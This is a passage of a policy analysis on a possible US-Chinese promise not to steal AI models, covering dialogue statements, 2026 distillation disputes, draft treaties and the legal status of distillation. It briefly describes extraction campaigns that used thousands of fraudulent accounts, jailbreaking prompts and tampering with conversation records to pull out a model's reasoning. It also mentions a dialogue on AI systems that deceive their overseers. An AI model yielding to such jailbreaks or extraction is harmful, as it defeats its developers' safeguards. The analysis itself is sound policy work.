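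This view makes the loss easy to explain, but it gives China little reason to sign. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that China's models are almost all open source, and a country that publishes its weights has less to lose from theft. China would still gain protection for its unpublished models and training methods, and perhaps for military systems if the promise covered them. The property view also raises disputes about what the owner owns. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, notes that the legal status of distillation is ambiguous and that American firms have used similar methods among themselves. In Xiao's view, Washington has recast a dispute about technical methods and intellectual property as one about security.

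Theft may also make the AI race more dangerous, though none of these writers explains how. Goldstein and Salib fear that a country that falls far behind could attack the leader before its advantage becomes permanent. *Before parity* similarly expects China to have more incentive for sabotage the further behind it believes it is. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, sees a paradox in which each country's search for security through technological advantage may leave both less secure, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

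If the danger comes from one country pulling far ahead, theft could reduce it by narrowing the gap. A government that can copy its rival's model has less reason to bomb the data centre. But a leader that expects theft also has less reason to slow down for safety, since its rival could take the latest model and continue from there. The leader may hide its work and rush to use each model before anyone copies it. It is unclear which effect would be stronger. Someone mainly concerned about the race could reasonably oppose a no-theft commitment, or support one only if the leader shared some of the benefits of its models.

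The other concern is that theft spreads dangerous abilities. Brundage and Werner worry that advanced systems are becoming easier to reproduce, and that someone could adapt one to invent a new pathogen. A state that steals a model creates a copy outside the owner's control, and criminals may find that copy easier to obtain. Both governments have reason to fear this, whichever of them built the model.

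A government that trusts its own security will think its stolen copy is safe, which may be why writers who worry about models spreading tend to propose that each state guard its own. To justify a no-theft commitment by the risk of spread, they would have to show that theft by states makes leaks to others more likely. Unlike the 2015 pledge, the resulting promise would cover military theft, because a copy in an army's data centre can leak too, and it could leave out commercially valuable models that are not especially dangerous.

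## What have unofficial US-Chinese dialogues said about protecting models?

Like the policy writers, experts in the best-known unofficial US-Chinese dialogues have repeatedly asked governments to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists, but have published almost nothing about governments stealing models from each other. The best evidence that the two countries share any concern about theft comes from a study of their rules and company papers, which its researchers hoped would help such dialogues choose topics.

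### What the two countries' documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These were government policies, company white papers and the technical papers that developers publish with new models. The researchers read them in the original languages and picked out 430 passages about AI risks or governance. They left out international declarations to see how each country describes its priorities to its own people.

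They then graded how far the two countries agreed on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" meant some overlap but important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. Two of the researchers graded each subject separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not formally measure how often the two agreed, so the grades are informed judgements.

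Of the eight risks they tracked, two received a strong grade (limited transparency to users and poor reliability), one a weak grade (privacy), and five a moderate grade, including weak cybersecurity. The cybersecurity grade covers two subjects. Siddiqui and colleagues found common ground on preventing the theft of model weights, but much less on the general security of the software around AI systems, which Chinese documents discuss more widely. The two countries are therefore probably closer on theft than the "moderate" grade suggests. The table lists the evidence on theft.

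| Country | Source | What it contains on theft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, with companies' voluntary commitments to the White House | Developers of powerful models disclose who holds the weights and how they protect them |
| China | 2021 industry report from several AI laboratories | A warning that models can be stolen |
| China | Tencent report on the safety of large models | Measures to protect weights and prevent leaks inside a company |
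| China | Standard from a national cybersecurity committee | Service providers separate the systems that train models from those that run them |

This evidence is limited, and it comes from different kinds of institution in each country. The American material is an order by President Biden and promises companies made to the government. The Chinese material comes from companies, an industry group and a standards committee. It shows that people who build Chinese models worry about losing them, but reveals little about how China's security services regard taking other people's models. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's order after the researchers had finished their analysis. They expect a good deal of continuity in American policy, but their examples are export controls and standards, not the protection of weights.

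### From a shared worry to a shared enemy

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments strengthen their official dialogue on AI and national security, with one group seeking agreement on how to keep advanced AI from spreading to non-state actors. They argue that sources in both countries stress preventing the theft of model weights, and that both countries would worry about non-state actors with significant cyber capabilities.

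The rest of the reasoning is presumably that criminals and terrorists are the only thieves both governments can denounce without accusing each other. Of the many possible thieves each country has to fear, the most capable probably works for the other country, and a meeting about that thief would begin with accusations.

Even on this narrower subject, the two governments would have to agree on which models are dangerous before they could keep them from terrorists. The researchers found that Chinese evaluators tested AI models mainly for politically sensitive content and less for abilities that matter for national security. The evaluators placed hazardous chemicals in the same broad category as gambling and pornography.

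Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that the topics with the most common ground are not necessarily those where dialogue would be most valuable. Theft by criminals is easier to discuss than theft by states, but it may be the smaller part of the problem, since criminals are easier to keep out than leading state hackers.

Agreeing that theft is bad also does not commit either state to refrain from it. Everything in the table is advice or instruction to a model's owner, which a government could enforce at home while its intelligence service copied a rival's weights. This would be no more inconsistent than a spy agency encrypting its own messages while reading other people's. The study was also unlikely to find a reciprocal promise, because the researchers excluded the international declarations in which governments make such promises.

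### What the International Dialogues on AI Safety have asked for

The most prominent of these unofficial channels is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Its founders are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

The first meeting, at Ditchley Park in England, came closest to addressing laboratory security. The scientists wanted governments to require independent audits of frontier developers' "information security and model safety", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Auditors would presumably check whether an intruder could copy a model's weights, but the scientists did not mention theft or say which intruders a developer should be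 able to stop.

The scientists at Ditchley also proposed that governments define red lines that, once crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system "including all copies", and cooperate to preserve the ability to do this. The plan would fail if a foreign intelligence service secretly held a copy. This is a good reason for a no-theft commitment, though the scientists did not make that argument.

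In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines for AI systems. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out systems that copy themselves without explicit human approval and systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. Like the similar red lines in Andrade's essay, these would not stop a human spy, because an officer who orders the copying of a rival's model has approved it.

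The scientists also wanted governments to register advanced models, so that they would have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". They called for measures to prevent the proliferation of the most dangerous technologies, without saying to whom. Proliferation could in principle include a rival state stealing a model. But in the same sentence the scientists called for broad access to the benefits of AI, and their proposed remedy was multilateral institutions to govern the development of very advanced AI.

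The third statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice in September 2024, does not mention theft or the security of weights. It asks states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". Most governments would put model theft under competition, which may explain the omission. Some signatories did have something to lose from theft. They included a researcher at Anthropic and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, an overview on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

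The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. The scientists asked for safety assurances from developers, a global commitment to verifiable red lines, and investment in systems that are safe by design, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the meeting's statement. All three requests concern how AI systems behave, although a developer's safety assurance could include evidence that nobody can steal the model.

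The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was about attacks by people who use AI. The scientists expected non-state actors with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked states to "recognise the common threat" from the spread of these and biological capabilities and to commit to preventing it. They assigned particular responsibility to the United States and China. Tsinghua University describes the meeting in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) and published the full text in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

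The London statement advises developers of dangerous models to check users' identities, watch for misuse, give trusted defenders early access and delay wider release where necessary. Someone who stole the weights would escape all of these controls, yet the scientists did not ask developers to secure the weights. They wanted governments to help secure only one ingredient of AI, the most worrying data on pathogens.

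The English and Chinese versions of the London statement also define non-state actors differently. The English footnote includes "individuals, criminal groups, and other non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese footnote refers to actors without government authorisation, whose motives may include ideology and money. A private hacking company that works for a government would arguably be a non-state actor only under the English definition. If a treaty borrowed these definitions, a state that gave stolen weights to such a company might violate the English text but not the Chinese one.

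### The case for starting with non-state actors

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In 2026, Brookings published *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by four of the dialogue's participants on whether the United States and China could cooperate against these risks. The essays make the fullest case for cooperating on these risks first.

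Kyle Chan, whose essay the other three answer, points out that most of the world's top models and most powerful computing clusters are in the United States or China. Both countries also have infrastructure that terrorists could attack. He proposes common safety guidelines for models, so that an attacker cannot switch to whichever country's models are less restricted. The governments would also share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and set up an emergency hotline that one government could use to tell the other that an attack which seemed to come from its own territory was the work of an impostor.

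Zheng Lefeng argues that cooperating to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties should be easier than other kinds of cooperation, because its advantages derive "less from mutual restraint" on national AI development than from a shared interest. Qi Haotian similarly argues that small practical steps build trust in a way that ambitious opening declarations do not. By these standards, a no-theft commitment is a poor place to begin, because it would ask for restraint immediately and would start as a declaration.

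Zheng thinks, however, that cooperation between two countries will not be enough, since attackers can use the least regulated systems anywhere. Michael O'Hanlon doubts that information sharing and safety standards can work unless the major powers act with a shared purpose and stop deploying advanced technologies against one another. If he is right, the United States and China cannot cooperate against terrorists for long without addressing their rivalry.

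None of the four mentions the theft of weights, and Chan's starting point suggests why. He writes that for several hundred dollars anyone can use models that outperform almost all human programmers, and a criminal has little reason to steal what is already for sale. This reasoning is weaker for a restricted model like Mythos, which a criminal could hardly get without stealing it.

Publication is a harder problem for any duty to keep models from third parties. Taken literally, the duty would forbid open-weight releases of dangerous models. That would be a large concession from China, whose developers publish most of their models. The Chinese authors seem aware of this. Qi opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion", and Zheng wants to avoid comprehensive denial of technology. The London scientists proposed a compromise in which developers would delay some releases and remove dangerous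 biological material from the training data. If the duty covered only models kept private by their owners, it would mostly protect American ones, as a no-theft commitment would.

### Other channels

One clear reference to theft comes from a workshop that Concordia AI held with the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore. Its summary calls the security of models against theft and interference "an important and neglected mitigation". This statement is about defending models, and the workshop was not specifically a US-Chinese dialogue.

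The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, says in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that such talks have focused on sharing good practice, including computing-power thresholds, model registration and risk evaluation. It says they have also informed later official negotiations. If they continue to do so, the omission of theft matters, because officials are unlikely to find tested wording on it in the published statements.

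Participants may have discussed theft in private. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. If a retired official had suggested a promise not to steal models at such a meeting, there might be no public record of it.

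### Would a duty to guard models lead to a promise not to steal them?

Working together to guard models could help the two governments reach a no-theft commitment, since both would require them to agree on which models matter, whom to call when one is stolen and what counts as evidence of theft. Officials who had worked together on a few criminal cases might also find it easier to raise a theft by a state, as Qi's argument about trust would suggest.

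The history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. Siddiqui and colleagues cite American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety and security as proof that rivals can work together on dangerous technology, and Zheng takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a partial model. Both are fair examples of cooperation. But the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, prohibits nuclear powers from giving their weapons to others and has no clause against spying on each other's. The two superpowers kept spying on each other's weapons for the rest of the Cold War. Their cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons was useful, but it did not lead to an agreement to stop.

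The two duties could overlap when the thief is a contractor. Suppose the United States told China about a Chinese hacker who had copied an American model to sell it, and the hacker also did work for China's Ministry of State Security. China would have to investigate someone its own agency relied on, or refuse and weaken the arrangement. American contractors could put Washington in the same position. A few such cases might lead the governments to discuss their own conduct, but they might just as easily lead both to stop sharing names.

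Negotiators could also word the duty to cover stolen copies. Each government would promise to secure every frontier model it holds, regardless of how it was obtained, and never to pass one to a non-state actor. Neither would have to admit to a theft. This would reduce the risk that a stolen model spreads further, but it would tacitly accept the first theft. Outsiders also could not inspect a copy whose existence the holder denies.

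For now, a joint duty to keep models from third parties seems more like a substitute for a no-theft commitment than a step toward one. Its supporters recommend it largely because it doesn't restrict what the two states do to each other, and a government that signed it could claim to be acting on model theft without restraining its own spies. It may still be worth having, since a leak to terrorists would harm both countries. It would start to look like a step toward a no-theft commitment if the governments agreed that it covered theft by hackers working for a state.

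## Has either government offered such a promise, and would it cover distillation?

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have offered the other a promise not to steal AI models, or asked for one. American officials spent much of the year accusing Chinese companies of theft and threatening to punish them, and Chinese officials rejected the charge. Most of the accusations concerned distillation, so a promise that covered only model weights would not have resolved the dispute.

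### The accusations of early 2026

The laboratories complained before the government did. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers in bulk, and had sent requests through other services to get around its restrictions. Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

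Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that commercial proxy services ran the accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 of them at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic to make them harder to spot. When Anthropic banned some accounts, others took their place within hours. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, so DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made up only a small part of the traffic.

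These figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot easily check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. But the figures are specific, and OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their own models. The figures do not measure how much the Chinese models gained, which is hard to determine from outside.

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract the abilities of American models. The next day Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said that foreign groups, most of them in China, were carrying out "industrial-scale" distillation, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026). In a memorandum to government departments, quoted in Asia Times, Kratsios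 wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking", meaning prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules. He promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable, but announced no penalties.

Kratsios wrote that the government had information to support the charge, but the memo included little of it. Although it argues for sanctions, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) acknowledges that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted laboratories, and that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any Chinese company's work.

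Kratsios also conceded that models built through distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Distillation differs in this from stealing the weights, which gives the thief the whole model.

On 24 April the State Department sent a cable to American embassies and consulates around the world. Reuters saw the cable, and its report appears in Dawn as *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). Diplomats were to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of US AI models" with their foreign counterparts and warn them of the risks of using distilled models. The cable named the same three companies as Anthropic had. It also mentioned a separate message for Beijing, but Reuters did not report its contents. That message may have been a request that China restrain its companies, or simply a protest, but it is the closest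 thing to an American request reported from the spring.

China responded quickly but in general terms. Its embassy in Washington called the allegations of stealing "groundless" and a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. Embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu said China "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry urged the United States to respect the facts and promote more scientific exchange.

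These statements deny theft but do not clearly deny that Chinese companies trained their models on answers from American models. DeepSeek had earlier said, more specifically, that its V3 model learned from data collected by crawling the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI. The word "intentionally" leaves open the possibility that V3 learned from ChatGPT's answers, since a crawler can collect them wherever people have posted them.

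In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI and national security. It gave several agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships could include shared intelligence, help with vetting staff and better security at data centres. These measures would make American models harder to copy without requiring China's agreement.

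### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

The dispute escalated in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. American officials accused the company of distilling it from Fable 5, an advanced Anthropic model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called distillation "unacceptable" and said "we have the ability to sanction them", according to Semafor. The Commerce Department was already investigating whether Chinese firms, including Moonshot, had illegal access to advanced American chips.

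A Reuters report carried by The Standard gives no evidence for the accusation about Fable 5, and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI's complaint about people affiliated with Moonshot concerned OpenAI's own models, so it does not help show that Kimi K3 came from Fable 5. The accusation may well be true, since Anthropic had accused Moonshot of the same conduct in February, but the public case for it in July was weaker than the one Anthropic made in February.

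American officials disagreed about how to respond. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, had said in early 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In July 2026 he argued that the leading American laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition, and wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop". These positions are compatible, since someone can believe that distillation happened and still doubt that sanctions are the right answer, particularly when the companies asking for help would sell more without their cheaper rivals.

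Beijing, meanwhile, was considering limits on foreign access to its own leading models. Reuters described this as possible retaliation, and Semafor as an attempt to protect China's frontier technology. The second explanation would matter for a no-theft commitment, because China would have more to lose from theft if its developers kept more of their models closed.

The threatened sanctions did not follow quickly. Zhou (2026), in the mid-October newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. American exporters need a licence to supply organisations on that list. Meanwhile, Anthropic reported more large-scale distillation attempts in October and stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, a technique that had helped people extract the model's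 reasoning.

Congress moved slowly too. On 22 October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a second bill, under which federal experts would write guidance for companies. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the first bill, against model theft, in a student article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Supporters had hoped to attach that bill to the annual defence bill. On 4 December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) named three measures that congressional leaders had cleared for the defence bill. All three dealt with chips or the machines that make them rather than model theft, though the final text had yet to appear.

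The trade truce between the two countries may be one reason for restraint. Under it, the Trump administration was to hold off on new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady supply of Chinese minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. That understanding was under strain by November, when Washington published new rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

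### Is distillation theft?

A company that distills a rival's model uses the service much as any customer does, but American laboratories' terms of use forbid training competing models on the answers. The laboratories also bar users in China, which is why the accused companies allegedly needed false accounts.

Breaking a contract is not usually a crime, and whether distillation breaks any other American law is uncertain. Just Security's article on imposing costs considers two laws. Trade-secret law might apply, but whether answers that a company sells to the public can be trade secrets is a new legal question. The main law against computer hacking may fit better, because the accused used false credentials to get past access restrictions. Under either law, prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to trial. The table separates acts that people often confuse in public debate.

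| What the rival does | Does it break the terms of use? | Does it break existing American law? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys answers openly and trains a model on them | Yes, if the terms forbid it | Unclear |
| Uses false accounts to get round a ban | Yes | Possibly, as unauthorised access to a computer |
| Tricks the model into showing hidden reasoning | Probably | Possibly, as theft of a trade secret, but this is untested |
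| Breaks into the owner's servers and copies the weights | The thief may never have accepted any | Yes |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would settle part of this by creating a new category, the "model extraction attack." The bill defines this as extracting a private model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model, through questioning that gets around access controls, uses false credentials or violates terms that specifically forbid training on the answers. Breaching such a term would be enough, even if the customer gave its real name. Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of questions, the use of many accounts together, or a match between the questions and the development of another model.

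Despite its title, the bill is poorly suited to the theft of weights. Its opening section lists weights among the things attackers acquire, but its definition concerns querying a model, which someone copying files does not need to do. The bill also applies only when the model's owner is American and the attacker is foreign, so an American start-up that distilled Claude in the same way would face no penalty under it.

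The American case for calling distillation "theft" rests first on deception, because people who open thousands of false accounts know that the owner would refuse them. It also rests on economics. American laboratories spend heavily on training and hope to recover the money by selling access, which is harder when a competitor takes the abilities cheaply and then releases a model for free. Kratsios saw "nothing innovative about systematically extracting and copying" American work, as quoted in The Signal's *US warns of 'industrial-scale' efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026).

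The American case against distillation also includes security and strategic concerns. Just Security's article cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. Export controls on chips are meant to preserve that gap, but distillation lets Chinese companies benefit from computing power they are not allowed to buy. Distilled models may also lose the original's safeguards and end up in Chinese military systems. These may be good reasons to stop distillation, but they do not make it theft, since a Chinese company that built an equally capable model without using American models' answers would raise the same military worries.

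The fullest Chinese reply is *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), published in May by a research centre at Fudan University. It argues that distillation has been a standard technique since 2015 and that Western researchers have used it on other people's models. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, for example, were trained on output from OpenAI's models. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method. There is no clear legal precedent on whether training on the output of a competitor's model infringes the competitor's intellectual property. In the centre's view, Americans call the practice theft only when Chinese companies do it.

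The article also accuses Anthropic of similar conduct, citing the proposed $1.5 billion settlement it agreed to in 2025 with authors who accused it of downloading millions of pirated books to train its models. This is an effective point about consistency, and the Just Security article raises a similar objection about data that American laboratories scraped from the internet. But it does not show that distillation is acceptable, because if training on books without permission was wrong, training on a model's answers without permission may be wrong as well.

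The centre gives a weaker example for its claim that American companies distill Chinese models too. It cites Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor's American developer built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, so the developer did not have to evade a ban, though it was slow to credit Moonshot, which is a smaller offence.

The centre is more convincing when it argues that distillation cannot explain everything Chinese companies have achieved. A model's answers reveal little about how to design an efficient network, and DeepSeek has published its own designs for processing long texts with less computation. American accusations also vary in scope. Kratsios accused Chinese entities of exploiting American expertise, which is narrower than saying that Chinese progress depends on it.

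Neither side has fully answered the other's best argument. The Fudan article mentions Anthropic's allegation of mass false accounts but neither disputes nor defends the practice, while American officials say little about why the same technique is normal in the United States. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who called distillation's legal status ambiguous, worries mainly that "security narratives" will be used to exclude other countries. The evidence best supports distinguishing between training on a competitor's answers, which is common though contracts often forbid it, and evading a ban with thousands of false accounts, which is deceptive and which courts might well find illegal.

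### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Better-sourced accounts of the May meeting indicate that they agreed only to hold talks on AI, though some news aggregators reported that they had signed a pact. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that there would be talks, and two months later Reuters still described them as planned for September. Coverage of a July dispute that threatened to end the talks before they began would surely have mentioned a signed pact, but it did not. An unpublished document is possible, but there is no good evidence of one.

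The September meeting produced more. The United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Both governments described it as a way to talk about the dangers of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* summarizes the AI outcome of the May and September meetings as an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks.

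In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The American government had not yet published its own account at the time of that report. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed global rules that might constrain it. Trump's objection does not necessarily rule out a promise between the two countries, but it suggests little interest in new commitments on AI.

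China's Foreign Ministry also said that the leaders would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but gave no details or timetable. Its statement did not mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), although a new American chip rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Beijing may therefore have left out other contentious subjects, so the absence of theft from the published results is weak evidence that the leaders did not discuss it in private.

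Model theft does not appear in the reported agenda or results of any of the three meetings, although the United States had raised distillation with China through diplomats in April. By July the issue looked more likely to endanger the AI dialogue than to be discussed in it. Paul Triolo warned that Chinese retaliation against sanctions could "scuttle both the AI dialogue and the September 24 meeting", so officials who wanted the dialogue to survive had a reason to keep theft out of it. The Americans in the room in Shenzhen knew the complaint well, since Trump was accompanied by Bessent, who had threatened sanctions, and Marco Rubio, whose State Department had sent the April cable.

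### Neither side has asked for a mutual promise

Washington's complaints in 2026 were about what Chinese companies do, and it has not publicly suggested that American agencies would accept the same limits. The June memorandum gives reason to doubt that they would. Besides protecting American models, it instructs the director of national intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten the United States, and its definition of those technologies includes AI models. This does not necessarily mean stealing weights, since analysts can learn a good deal from research papers and from Chinese models that anyone can download. But a promise that barred copying foreign models for any purpose would limit how American agencies could carry out the instruction.

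China has not asked for a mutual promise either, as far as the public record shows. Liu's remark about protecting intellectual property stated a general principle, and Liu also denied that there was anything to stop. Beijing might find it easy to sign a promise not to steal, since it says its companies have stolen nothing, but proposing one during this dispute could look like an admission.

The nearest thing to a proposal comes from outside government. Just Security's two articles suggest that Washington should hold back or ease sanctions if Chinese laboratories give "verifiable commitments" to end their distillation campaigns and dismantle the networks of false accounts. Chinese companies would be making this promise under pressure, and American companies and intelligence agencies would make no promises of their own.

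### Writing distillation into a promise

A no-theft commitment binds states, not the companies accused of distillation. American agencies have alleged only that the Chinese government probably knew what six firms were doing. The House bill would require the executive branch to identify any foreign government agencies that had given the attackers material help. If an investigation found such help, the promise could apply to distillation as the 2015 pledge applied to hacking, provided that both governments agreed to call distillation theft.

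The United States and China are unlikely to agree soon that such a promise covers distillation. China would have to accept that a method its developers regard as ordinary is a form of stealing, while the United States has many more closed models to protect. It would also have to police how private companies use foreign websites. The drafters could avoid the argument by explicitly excluding distillation, but American laboratories would complain that the agreement ignored the form of copying they report most often.

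A rule about false accounts might be easier to accept. Each government would promise not to run or support networks that use fraudulent identities to access the other country's AI services, and to act against such networks on its own territory when the other side supplied evidence. China could accept this without conceding anything about distillation. The House bill already defines the businesses that supply such accounts, with an exception for services that help people reach the internet to speak freely. An agreement would need a similar exception, because many Chinese users of American AI services probably hide their location for reasons unrelated to distillation.

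The rule would have to protect Chinese services too, which the House bill does not do. That protection would matter more to Beijing if it carried out the restrictions it was considering in July, since Chinese companies would then have closed services of their own to protect. Violations would still be hard to prove. Kyle Chan told the Associated Press that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Usually only the company that runs the service can search those requests, so the evidence against an accused government would come from a foreign competitor of its own firms.

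## Would the promise stand alone or form part of a wider AI accord?

Neither government has proposed a text, so the form of a no-theft commitment is still open. The options range from exchanging information without promising anything to signing a treaty that limits AI development itself and covers theft as one subject among many. The form largely determines what a state could get in return for ending its spying.

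### From regular talks to a joint pledge

The lightest form is the regular meeting of technical experts that MacCarthy and Schonander recommended in July 2026, with no negotiated text and no promise by either side to stop stealing models. The experts would discuss a few dangers: AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with building weapons of mass destruction, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. They could also compare ways to harden AI systems against attack, which would make theft more difficult. The two sides might agree to contact each other between meetings about urgent events, which would probably include the theft of a model.

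A slightly more formal option is for each government to state the same intention at the same time. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander think this might be a model for any understanding from the AI talks. They say neither side's restraint depended on the other's, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

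Parallel statements suit nuclear weapons better than theft, because a promise not to steal makes sense only if the other side makes it too. In parallel statements on theft, each side would implicitly promise to refrain only as long as the other did.

A joint pledge would make the exchange explicit. Even the 2015 pledge did not really stand alone, because it came with a ministerial dialogue, a hotline and a long list of other summit results. Nobody appears to have drafted an equivalent for AI models. Triolo's red line on model theft was one item in a list.

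### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a much wider accord comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Their draft has fifteen articles and would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections.

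The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train models that existed before the agreement.

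These limits are low. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twenty times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas inspectors can estimate the number of operations in advance.

Inspectors can enforce such a limit only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the limit. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and other methods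 to check that the chips were not training a forbidden model. Owners would have to switch off any hardware that inspectors could not verify.

Better training methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit on training computation would still allow steadily stronger models. They would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

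Scher and colleagues also sketch six stages, which they describe as a possible path and not a recommendation.

1. The two heads of state issue a declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.
2. The two governments exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, which leave out weights and algorithms, and warn each other of large training runs.
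3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Members work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They build it safely.

A no-theft clause would fit most easily into the opening declaration, next to the promise on cyberattacks, because it would not have to wait for the later inspections. Scher and colleagues do not include one there. The promise on cyberattacks would not cover model theft either, since AI laboratories are not among the listed infrastructure and a thief normally wants to leave the victim's systems working.

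### What the draft says about models and secrets

None of the fifteen articles forbids members to steal each other's models. Four of them contain rules that come near the subject.

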